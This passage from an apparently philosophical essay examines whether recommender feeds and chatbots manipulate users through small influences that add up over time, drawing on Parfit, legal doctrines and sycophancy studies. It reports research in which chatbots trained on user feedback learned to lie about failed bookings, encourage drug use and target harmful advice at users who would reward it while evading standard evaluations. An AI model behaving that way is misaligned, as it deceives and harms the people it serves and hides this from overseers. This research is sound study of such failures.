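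They do not settle on one definition of manipulation. They think covertness is probably necessary, but see problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but a definition without it may cover accidents, such as a harmful output that a system tries once while exploring at random.

### A two-step example

Suppose a system will recommend either item A or item B to a user in two rounds. Item A produces 0.5 units of engagement each time. Item B produces only 0.4 the first time, but it changes the user's taste and produces 0.8 the second time.

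| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Item B, if the user's taste stayed the same | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A system that counts only the next round picks A, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. A system that counts both rounds picks B, because 1.2 is higher than 1.0. Nobody asked for the change in taste, and the system's objective includes only engagement. But the bottom row shows that the same system would pick A if tastes were fixed, so it picks B only because the user's taste changes. The change is therefore a means to higher engagement and not just a side effect, and the system has an incentive to bring it about.

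In practice, systems that plan ahead usually give later rewards less weight. If this one multiplies the second round by a factor γ between 0 and 1, it picks B whenever

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which is true for any γ above one third. Even a system that counts the second round at half its value would change the user's taste.

A company can get the same result without building a system that optimises for the long term. Suppose it tests two short-sighted formulas, one of which happens to favour A and the other B. If it compares total engagement after both rounds, it will keep the formula that favours B. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning may push systems towards long-term strategies in this way, even when each model optimises a short-term measure. They also reported in 2023 that platforms including YouTube and Meta seemed to be considering methods that optimise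 long-term measures directly. One of the original reasons for these methods was to reduce clickbait, so an attempt to curb crude short-term tricks could make subtler long-term influence more likely.

Engineers can remove the incentive by scoring the second round as if the user's taste had not changed, which leaves B with 0.8. But removing it is not always desirable. The same numbers would fit a series of videos about fasting or a piano course that is dull at first and rewarding later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such a program would be useless without an incentive to change what pupils believe. An incentive to change someone is therefore not enough for manipulation in any sense that should worry people.

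The example does help with the gap in Klenk's definition. If a feed favours videos about fasting because people who acquire a taste for them watch more, the change in taste is part of how it keeps them watching. The woman's distrust of her doctor would also be part of how it does this if distrustful people watched more and the company's tests had selected the formula for that reason. If her distrust made no difference to her viewing, it would still be a side effect.

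### What training on user feedback has produced

The idea that a chatbot could learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to was largely theoretical until late 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested it on several small language models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They trained the models further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

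Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, since users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The researchers had chosen situations in which they expected bad behaviour to be rewarded, so the results do not show how often this happens in real products. But they had not told the model to lie or given it examples of lying.

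In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and gave them harmful advice, while mostly giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this. An average over all users would also hide most of the harm.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

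Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private notes before answering. The notes almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. This looks like intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion. The targeting is better evidence of intent, because a chatbot that reliably gives harmful advice only to people who will reward it is not doing so by accident.

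These experiments provide less evidence about cumulative influence, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour. The results support the claim that manipulation can arise in single replies without anyone intending it, but not yet the claim that a chatbot would learn to change someone gradually over months.

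Since then, researchers have done more to train models on real users' reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method for learning from users' conversations and long-term history, and recommends going further by updating a model continually while people use it. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on how people respond in real conversations. Its labelling instructions give a reply 4 on a five-point scale when the user builds on it with excitement, interest or approval. If the user's reaction is unclear, the labeller may consider the quality of the reply. A kind but one-sided reply to the man about his brother could easily get a 4.

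*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also provides some evidence about which replies a measure of engagement would reward. It analyses conversations of people who in some cases exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message in which either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. People who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up romance, so this does not prove that such messages keep people talking. But if a company rewarded length alone, training could favour these messages whether or not they do.

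*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models on real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The researchers separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Neither measurement requires deciding whether the model intends anything.

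### When a company learns of the effect

The remaining claim, that the makers intended only engagement, is sometimes doubtful. Klenk cites Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said its creators knew they were making something that would "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". But Klenk also observes that what anyone at the company intended is only loosely connected to what happened to a particular user. It is usually more useful to ask what the company knew.

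In the invented figures from earlier, 60 of every 1,000 people stop taking a medicine under one ranking formula and 40 under another. Suppose a company adopts the first formula in January without suspecting this. In June its own researchers discover the difference, and it keeps the formula because people watch more. The company still doesn't intend anyone to stop taking the medicine, and would be just as pleased if everyone took it and watch time stayed high, but from June onwards it is knowingly choosing a formula that leads more people to stop.

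Lawyers and philosophers distinguish several states of mind that fall short of intention:

| State of mind | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has seen the June result and keeps the formula. |
| Recklessness | Its staff warn of a serious risk, and it goes ahead anyway. |
| Wilful blindness | It strongly suspects the effect and cancels the study that would confirm it. |
| Negligence | It never considers the risk, although a careful company would have done. |

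The philosopher Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that recklessness can be enough for manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her view, manipulators need not be aware of intending to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how. This is close to Klenk's view, but it still requires a person or company with a state of mind, whereas his functional reading does not. Baron's view also fits how people assign blame. Gunnemyr and Touborg, writing on blameworthiness, quote the philosopher P. F. Strawson's remark that we react to other people's ill will but also to their "indifference or lack of concern".

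However, knowing about a harm does not make someone a manipulator. Carmakers know that some of their customers will die in crashes, but they don't manipulate those customers by selling them cars. Knowledge can replace the intention to mislead only if the company's formula changes people's minds in a way that has little to do with good reasons, and the company knows this or disregards a serious risk of it. The June result alone doesn't establish this, because the extra 20 people might have learned about real side effects and made a sensible decision. It would be different if the researchers had found that these people mostly saw stories about bad doctors and hardly any about good ones.

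The case against the company is stronger when changing people is what produces the engagement. If it learns that the formula favouring item B does better only because it changes users' tastes, and keeps the formula for the extra engagement, it can no longer say that it would be just as pleased had nobody's tastes changed. This is very close to intending the change. Similarly, a company that finds that people return to its chatbot because it agrees with them, and keeps rewarding agreement, is using agreement as a means. The man's break with his brother is still a side effect, though perhaps now a foreseeable one.

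If only actual knowledge counted, companies would have a reason not to investigate. Carroll and colleagues point out that a company that demonstrated manipulation in its own product would probably suffer for it, and that executives may decline to fund research that threatens profits. Treating wilful blindness like knowledge would weaken this incentive. It would not cover every company that fails to run a long study, because wilful blindness requires a company to suspect a problem and choose not to check.

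Negligence seems too weak to make someone a manipulator. A teacher who should have checked a textbook but didn't has not manipulated her pupils. But a court can hold a company liable for negligence without deciding whether it manipulated anyone. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too.

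Courts generally reject the objection that only a company's employees, and not the company itself, can know or disregard something. For example, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, in a case about data privacy, misinformation and other matters unrelated to feed design (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). It is harder to say what a company must have known about the effect of a feed or a chatbot, because the effect may show up only in comparisons of many users over months.

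## How small influences can add up to a wrong

A company that knows what its feed does to people over a year can still point out that each recommendation has almost no effect. It might argue that an act wrongs nobody if nobody can feel its effect, so a year of such acts wrongs nobody either. Philosophers have debated this reasoning for decades, mostly in discussions of pollution, overfishing and consumer choices. Their standard test case is a thought experiment about torture.

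### Parfit's torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, each victim attached to a machine and already in mild pain. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns the switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet each of these "Harmless Torturers" can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

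Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly as they used to, and he offers two explanations. First, if pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer causes a great deal of suffering, spread thinly over a thousand people. Second, even if no torturer harms anyone by himself, they do harm people together, and each knows that people will suffer if enough of them press the button and believes that enough of them will.

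Parfit uses an example about relieving suffering to show that unnoticeable effects can matter. A thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded, painfully thirsty men. Each pint would give each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he wouldn't notice. Suppose that a change nobody notices never makes thirst less bad, and that steps that aren't improvements individually can't add up to an improvement. Then drinking a whole pint would relieve the men no more than drinking a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit rejects the first assumption. He adds that someone who rejects the second instead must still admit that acts can be wrong because of their combined effects.

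Parfit was less sure about a variation in which only one torturer acts, pressing his button once when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. Many people think this Single Torturer does nothing wrong, so in 1984 Parfit preferred to appeal to what groups do, as the less controversial explanation. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) recounts that he leaned the other way in a later printing, where he asked how it could matter whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other people or with nature.

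McMahan agrees that it doesn't matter, but he thinks the wrong depends on more than the total amount of pain. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors", who each cause a barely noticeable pain to a different thousand people, so that a million people are slightly annoyed and nobody is in agony. Each Inflictor causes as much pain in total as a Harmless Torturer who inflicts pains of the same size, but it is hard to believe that the Inflictor acts as badly. McMahan thinks this is because the Harmless Torturer adds to something terrible happening to a particular person. By the same reasoning, a thousand pushes in one direction on one user are worse than one push on each of a thousand users.

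### Whether every small act makes a difference

Shelly Kagan thinks the puzzle rests on a mistake. *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) starts with a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but about one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore one more chicken raised on a factory farm, and a buyer who doesn't know the day's total should act on that expected effect.

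He then argues that the torture case works the same way. If we ask the victim at every setting from 0 to 1,000 whether he is in pain, he says no at 0 and yes at 1,000. His answer has to change somewhere, so at least one turn of the switch must make a perceptible difference, even if nobody knows in advance which one. The difference may be very slight, perhaps a change from reporting mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred to reporting it eleven times.

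Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, challenged this in 2011. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, summarises her as objecting that Kagan's argument depends on questionable claims about how reliably people report their experiences and on controversial claims about vagueness. A fish population can lose its ability to recover without the removal of any one fish making the difference. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that Nefsky found serious flaws in the argument but did not show that its conclusion is false. He thinks the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, but that the victim may be unable to perceive it.

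Nefsky is not satisfied with Parfit's appeal to the group either. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she retells the torture story with a single victim and a single dial, which a thousand people each turn up by one notch. She asks why I should count as a member of the group that hurts him if my notch makes no difference. The same difficulty arises in explaining why someone should give water. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) points out that telling people to do their part in relieving thirst is no use if they think their pint would be useless, because giving a useless pint doesn't seem to be a part of relieving thirst.

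Her own answer, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is to reject the assumption that people can help to bring something about only if they make a difference to it. A pint can be progress towards relieving the men's thirst even if they would have felt the same without it.

Another argument, by Zach Barnett, avoids most of these disputes. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) discusses a version in which ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to a full canteen at the top. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top and everyone else move down a step. If losing a single drop never makes anyone worse off, her plan relieves her thirst and harms no one. But if the travellers did this ten thousand times, everyone would be back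 on their original step, even though each round had supposedly reduced the total suffering. So losing a drop must sometimes make someone worse off.

Elga adapts this to one victim, which brings it closer to a feed. Suppose a machine causes no discomfort at level 0 and horrible discomfort at level 1,000, and one of two lotteries will decide the setting. The first draws a level from 1 to 1,000, and the second from 0 to 999. If no level is worse than the one just below it, the first lottery can't be worse than the second. But the lotteries differ only in that the first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 1,000 where the second has the same chance of level 0, so the first is plainly worse. Anyone who says "this step makes no difference" about every step is therefore wrong about at least one of them, even if we can't tell which.

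### One designer in place of a thousand torturers

The torture case is difficult mainly because a thousand different people act. A feed is more like the Bad Old Days, in which one torturer turns the switch a thousand times on one victim. Parfit considers it absurd to say that this torturer does nothing wrong, and he explains the wrong by the total effect of the man's acts. One company likewise makes all the recommendations a user sees, so it can't excuse each of them by pointing to the others. And while the torturer makes a thousand choices, the company makes one when it chooses a formula, and that choice can have a large effect even if no single video does.

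Kagan's method gives a similar result. In the invented figures from earlier, 20 more people in every 1,000 stop taking a medicine under one ranking formula than under another. If each of the 1,000 watches 1,000 videos in that time, one more person stops for every 50,000 views, so the risk from one view is negligible. But the company chooses the formula for all the views at once, and at the same rate, a million more people out of 50 million users would stop taking the medicine.

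The problem of many agents partly remains. Each video has its own maker, different engineers adjusted different weights, and the woman may also have read forums and talked to friends who distrust doctors. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that people do wrong when they ignore the risk that their act, unnoticeable alone, will combine with others to cause a noticeable effect. It would be harsh to apply this to someone who made one honest video about sleep and had no idea what the feed would put next to it. The company is much better placed to know. If its feed supplied only part of the influence and her friends the rest, the company is in the position of the Single Torturer, and on McMahan's view the other influences don't excuse it.

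The analogy is weaker in two other ways. First, the torturers know what their buttons do, and Parfit's principle about groups requires that knowledge, whereas a company may not know what its feed does until someone studies it. Second, agony is bad however it comes about, while a change of mind may be good. Parfit's examples undermine the excuse that every step was small, but they don't show whether the resulting change, or the way it came about, was objectionable.

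### When small effects add up and when they don't

Parfit stipulates that pain builds up in these examples. Whether effects on belief build up in the same way depends on how people respond to repeated messages, and simple arithmetic shows how much that response changes the total effect.

It is easiest to work with log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

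log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the woman starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that her medicine does more harm than good. Her odds are 1 to 99, or about −4.6 in log-odds, and each video adds 0.005 to the log-odds. One video moves her from 1% to about 1.005%, a change that neither she nor a researcher could detect. A thousand videos add 5, which brings the log-odds to about 0.4 and the probability to 60%.

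| Videos watched | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 250 | −3.35 | 3.4% |
| 500 | −2.10 | 11% |
| 750 | −0.85 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 60% |

Halfway through the series she still thinks the claim is very probably false. Someone who checked on her after 500 videos might reasonably conclude that the feed was having little effect.

This calculation assumes that the thousandth video is as effective as the first and that the effects don't fade. If people get used to a message, so that each video has 1% less effect than the one before, the total can never exceed 0.5, however long she watches, and her probability levels off at about 1.6%. If she instead forgets, so that 1% of the accumulated change fades between videos, the total also levels off at 0.5, but she would drift back towards her original view once she stopped watching.

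| Loss of effect, or fading, per video | Probability after 1,000 videos |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.6% |

Whether there is a problem at all therefore depends on a difference that would be very hard to measure in one sitting. Other influences also matter. If a conversation with a doctor she trusts lowered the log-odds by 2, it would cancel the effect of 400 videos.

Repetition raises a further doubt. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, point out that repeated exposures to the same advertisement, unlike rolls of a die, are not independent. Someone who has ignored an advertisement twenty times will probably ignore it again. Similarly, if the thousand videos repeat only fifty stories, and she gives each story weight only once, she ends up at 1.3%.

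A large number of outputs does not imply a large effect. The EU's AI Act refers to harms that may accumulate over time, but a critic of a particular service has to show that the service's harms do accumulate, which requires comparing groups of users.

Even if the videos raise her confidence to 60%, she need not have made a mistake. Adding 0.005 to the log-odds is the correct response to a piece of evidence that is about half a percent more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A thousand independent pieces of such evidence would justify her believing that the claim is probably true. The problem in the feed case is that the sample is lopsided. If she takes the videos to be typical, she will give them too much weight, even if she responds sensibly to each one.

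### Influence on a whole population

Benn and Lazar believe that looking for a wrong done to each user misses most of what is wrong with such systems. They define "Automated Influence" as using AI to analyse people's data and then target them with something intended to change their behaviour. This includes recommender systems as well as advertising. Interactional criticisms of it concern what one party does to another and the claims that individuals have against such treatment. Structural criticisms concern who ends up with power, knowledge and resources, as well as effects that are slight for each person but serious for society.

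They find the interactional complaint about manipulation fairly weak. In their view, influence is manipulative if it undermines someone's ability to decide in order to change what that person does, whether or not it is hidden. They accept that some automated influence fits this description, but they hold that manipulation is more serious the more likely it is to work and the worse the choice it leads to, and that online advertising seldom sways a given person and mostly affects which product they buy.

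Benn and Lazar are more worried about what they call stochastic manipulation, which has a low chance of changing any one person's behaviour but can still have a significant effect on a group. Shifting a fraction of a percent of voters can decide an election. Shoppers who follow Amazon's "Prime" badge may each get a good deal, but together they help Amazon put its competitors out of business. Benn and Lazar object most to a few people having this power over millions, and to only the companies knowing how well it works. They add that even a mistaken belief in such influence does damage, because people see little point in debating with fellow citizens whose opinions they think someone else controls.

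Benn and Lazar also argue that stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong the people it works on. Suppose someone tries the same trick on a hundred people, with a 1% chance of success each time, and it works on one. If that person had as serious a complaint as the victim of a trick that was almost certain to work, the other 99 would have complaints nearly as serious, since attempting a wrong is usually not much better than committing it. That seems implausible. Benn and Lazar conclude that a low chance of success makes the wrong less grave, because the attempt shows less disrespect.

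This argument works better for a single advertisement than for the feed or the chatbot. Stochastic manipulation adds up small effects across many people, while cumulative influence adds up small effects on one person. If a thousand videos took someone from 1% to 60%, the chance of changing her was not small. Benn and Lazar also concede that the damage to a person's autonomy is the same whatever the odds were, and that only the disrespect is smaller when the odds are low. Disrespect was never the main complaint in the woman's case, because nobody was trying to change her mind about her medicine. Benn and Lazar acknowledge, too, that people whose worldviews have changed significantly because of targeted advertising and recommendation algorithms have suffered "a morally serious species of manipulation".

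One can also reply that their approach replaces the concept of manipulation when the task was to widen it. Someone who owned every newspaper in a country and printed only fair, well-argued articles would have alarming power over public opinion, but he wouldn't be manipulating his readers. If a firm with fifty customers ran the agreeable chatbot, it would have no power over society, but the man would still have lost touch with his brother. How much power a company has therefore does not settle whether it manipulated him.

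Benn and Lazar's partial answer is that stochastic manipulation exploits weaknesses in how groups make decisions, such as people's failure to coordinate, much as ordinary manipulation exploits weaknesses in how individuals do. This makes it reasonable to call it manipulation of a group. But a definition that covered only groups would leave out people who are harmed alone, as in both running cases. The structural argument is more useful for deciding who should control recommender systems, and how they should answer to the public, than for defining manipulation. A wider definition needs a model of a wrong that one party does to one person through many acts, and several areas of law provide one.

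### How courts judge a series of acts as one wrong

People often wear each other down gradually, so courts and legislators have had to deal with conduct in which each incident looks minor on its own. The doctrine of undue influence lets a court set aside a contract, gift or will that someone made because another person had too much sway over them. In England and Wales, a 1997 statute makes harassment both a crime and a ground for a civil claim, and section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship an offence. In the United States, an employer can be liable for a hostile work environment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

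| Wrong | What joins the acts | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | Usually a relationship in which one person trusts or depends on the other | Often none; a court can presume undue influence without finding bad motives |
| Harassment | A course of conduct, on at least two occasions if there is one victim | The person knows, or ought to know, that it amounts to harassment |
| Coercive control | Repeated or continuous behaviour towards someone with a personal connection | The person knows, or ought to know, that it will have a serious effect |
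| Hostile work environment | Incidents that contribute to the same hostile environment | The mistreatment must be because of race, sex or another protected characteristic; for co-workers' conduct, the employer knew or should have known |

None of the four requires intent to cause the final harm, although in practice it is often present. Where the test is what someone "ought to know", negligence is enough.

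Undue influence comes closest to the chatbot case. In the English case of *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood with strict rules of poverty and obedience, and gave its superior nearly everything she owned. The relationship was enough to raise a presumption of undue influence, so the judges did not need to find a particular conversation that had produced the gifts. They also did not think the superior had acted dishonestly. The majority still refused to return the money, because the woman had waited too long after leaving. A man who confides in a chatbot every night may come to depend on its opinion in a similar way.

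However, this doctrine exists to undo transactions. A court could cancel an expensive subscription that the man bought under a chatbot's influence, but it can't cancel a quarrel or a decision to stop taking a medicine. English courts are also more cautious about wills than about lifetime gifts. With wills, they don't presume undue influence from a close relationship, so anyone who challenges a will must prove that somebody overpowered the wishes of the person who made it. Persuading a parent or appealing to their affection is allowed. Software would need a similar allowance, since people often want advice that influences them.

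The harassment statute is useful because it applies whether or not a person wrote each message. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company sent a former customer a series of bills and threatening letters for money she did not owe. It argued that she should have taken them less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim, observing that real people program the computer. A company can therefore be answerable for an automated series of messages as a whole.

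But harassment is unwelcome by nature, and the victim usually notices it at once. The woman opened the app herself every evening and liked what she saw. Harassment is a better comparison for a service that keeps sending notifications to someone who is trying to quit, or a companion chatbot that keeps messaging a user to say how much it misses him.

Coercive control is the best example of a pattern that matters more than its parts. According to *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, practice guidance on the offence, neither a one-off act nor acts several years apart are enough. Its examples include monitoring someone, isolating them, and controlling their clothes, food or money from day to day. An outsider who saw any one of these once might take it for an ordinary domestic disagreement. The chatbot case also ends in isolation, at least from one relative.

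Section 76 would not apply here, though, even if the chatbot were a person. The offence covers partners, former partners and relatives. It requires a "serious effect", meaning repeated fear of violence, or serious alarm or distress that disrupts the victim's daily life. The man felt neither while talking to the chatbot. He felt understood and was free to ignore what the chatbot said. The statute covers people who close off another person's choices, whereas an agreeable chatbot leaves the choices open but makes one of them look better than it is.

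*National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002) shows how courts can fit a cumulative wrong into rules that assume a single event. Abner Morgan, a Black employee of Amtrak, complained of racist jokes, insults and other mistreatment over several years. Title VII gave him 300 days to file a charge, and much of the mistreatment had happened more than 300 days before he filed. The Supreme Court held that a dismissal or a refusal to promote is a separate act with its own deadline. A hostile environment, by contrast, consists of many incidents, any one of which may be lawful on its own. A court can therefore consider the whole period, as long as one contributing incident falls within the deadline.

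The Supreme Court decided whether incidents belonged together by looking at whether they were of the same type, how often they occurred and whether the same managers were responsible. A year of recommendations would easily pass a similar test, because the same formula produced them all. A similar rule would also help users who realise only after nearly a year how a feed has been influencing them.

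The other requirements are harder to carry over. An employee must show that he found the environment abusive, that a reasonable person would too, and that the mistreatment was severe or pervasive. A court can add up racist jokes because each one is already a small instance of the hostility the employee complains about. A calm, truthful video about bedtime routines is not even slightly wrong in itself, so a court could treat a year of such videos as one wrong only by looking at how the system selected them.

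## Influence that reinforces what a person already believes

In the usual examples of manipulation, someone gets another person to think or do something new. But the man who talked to a chatbot about his brother already thought badly of him, and the chatbot mostly agreed. This is belief reinforcement, in which a system responds to a person's existing view with approval or selected support. A system that only agrees with a person seems to change nothing, so it is unclear how it could be manipulating them.

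### What agreement can change

The chatbot's agreement can change what the man believes, for instance if "he was thoughtless" turns into "he meant to hurt me" as they discuss it over several nights. It can also make him surer of a belief without changing it. It can remove occasions for doubt, because if he feels he has already talked the quarrel through, he may not ring his sister, who would have told him that his brother had just lost his job. And it can make him rely on the chatbot, so that he gives its next opinion more weight than before and his sister's less. Most of this would go unnoticed if somebody asked him in January and again in June whose fault the quarrel was, because he might give the same answer both times.

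### When agreement is evidence

It is often reasonable to become more confident because someone agrees with you. How much more depends on whether they would have agreed anyway. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A friend who agrees with you 80% of the time when you are right and 40% of the time when you are wrong gives you a ratio of 2. Bayes' rule then tells you how far to move:

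new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the man at first thinks there is a 1% chance that his brother planned the whole quarrel, or odds of 1 to 99. He raises the idea on ten evenings, and the chatbot agrees each time. If he gives each agreement the weight he would give the friend's, his odds double each time and reach 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

If the chatbot would have agreed with anything he suggested, the true ratio was 1 and its agreement should not have changed his belief. A more realistic chatbot might agree with 90% of correct ideas and 80% of wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 1.125.

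| Agreements | Ratio he assumes: 2 | Mostly agreeable chatbot: 1.125 | Chatbot that always agrees: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 7 | 56% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 3.2% | 1% |

He would overcount even with an honest friend, because a friend who hears the same story ten times still has only one opinion about it.

Everything the chatbot says in this example could be true. The man goes wrong because he doesn't know how often it agrees with people who are mistaken. The company that trained it is much better placed to find out. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example. If you ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, you will probably get an affirming answer either way. The man could run a similar test by opening a new conversation and telling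 the story as his brother would.

### Whether good reasoning protects people

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how a perfect reasoner, rather than a careless one, would fare with a chatbot. The simulated user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more confident she is of a view, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule before the next round.

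An impartial chatbot picks which piece of evidence to report at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and can invent evidence. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, measurably more users became this sure than with the impartial chatbot.

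Making the chatbot truthful helped but did not solve the problem. When the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the false view, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Each such fact multiplies her odds on the false view by 1.5, so her confidence in it passes 99% once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. This version of the model also fits the feed case fairly well, since the videos there were truthful but selected.

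Chandra and colleagues then gave users full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works, but users still had to estimate how often theirs was sycophantic. Far fewer users were misled, though some still were. They did worst with a moderately sycophantic chatbot, because they soon recognised one that flattered them constantly. Flattery was also harder to detect when the chatbot used true statements than when it invented evidence.

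The researchers chose the numbers in the model arbitrarily, so its rates aren't forecasts. The user in the model also hears about vaccines only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have doctors, relatives and newspapers. The model does show that agreement can lead someone badly astray even if they make no mistake in reasoning that a careful friend could point out.

### Experiments on quarrels and opinions

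The best-known experiments concern quarrels much like the man's. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers had, but the chatbots sided with them 51% of the time on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who got approval rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right and 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The other two experiments used imagined disputes and found larger effects, of 1.5 to 2.0 points on being in the right and 1.0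 to 1.5 points on willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

It is hard to say how much of this the approval caused, because the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the live conversations, the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). That might make many people contrite, which could explain some or all of the gap.

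Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

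This is the closest anyone has come to testing the chatbot case, and it is evidence against the simplest account, in which agreement steadily makes the man surer that his brother is to blame. It does not rule that account out, because participants talked to the chatbot every other day about a range of topics and it kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas the man went over one quarrel every night for months.

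There is more evidence of an effect on confidence for political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), a short conversation with a chatbot told to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. GPT-4o without that instruction had no significant effect on extremity. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the control group in the first experiment chatted about owning cats and dogs, so the comparison in that experiment was not with a hostile chatbot.

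In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of two things sycophantic chatbots do, and found that giving one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If that is right, a chatbot could validate users much less and still reinforce their beliefs just as strongly.

### A result that surprised the experts

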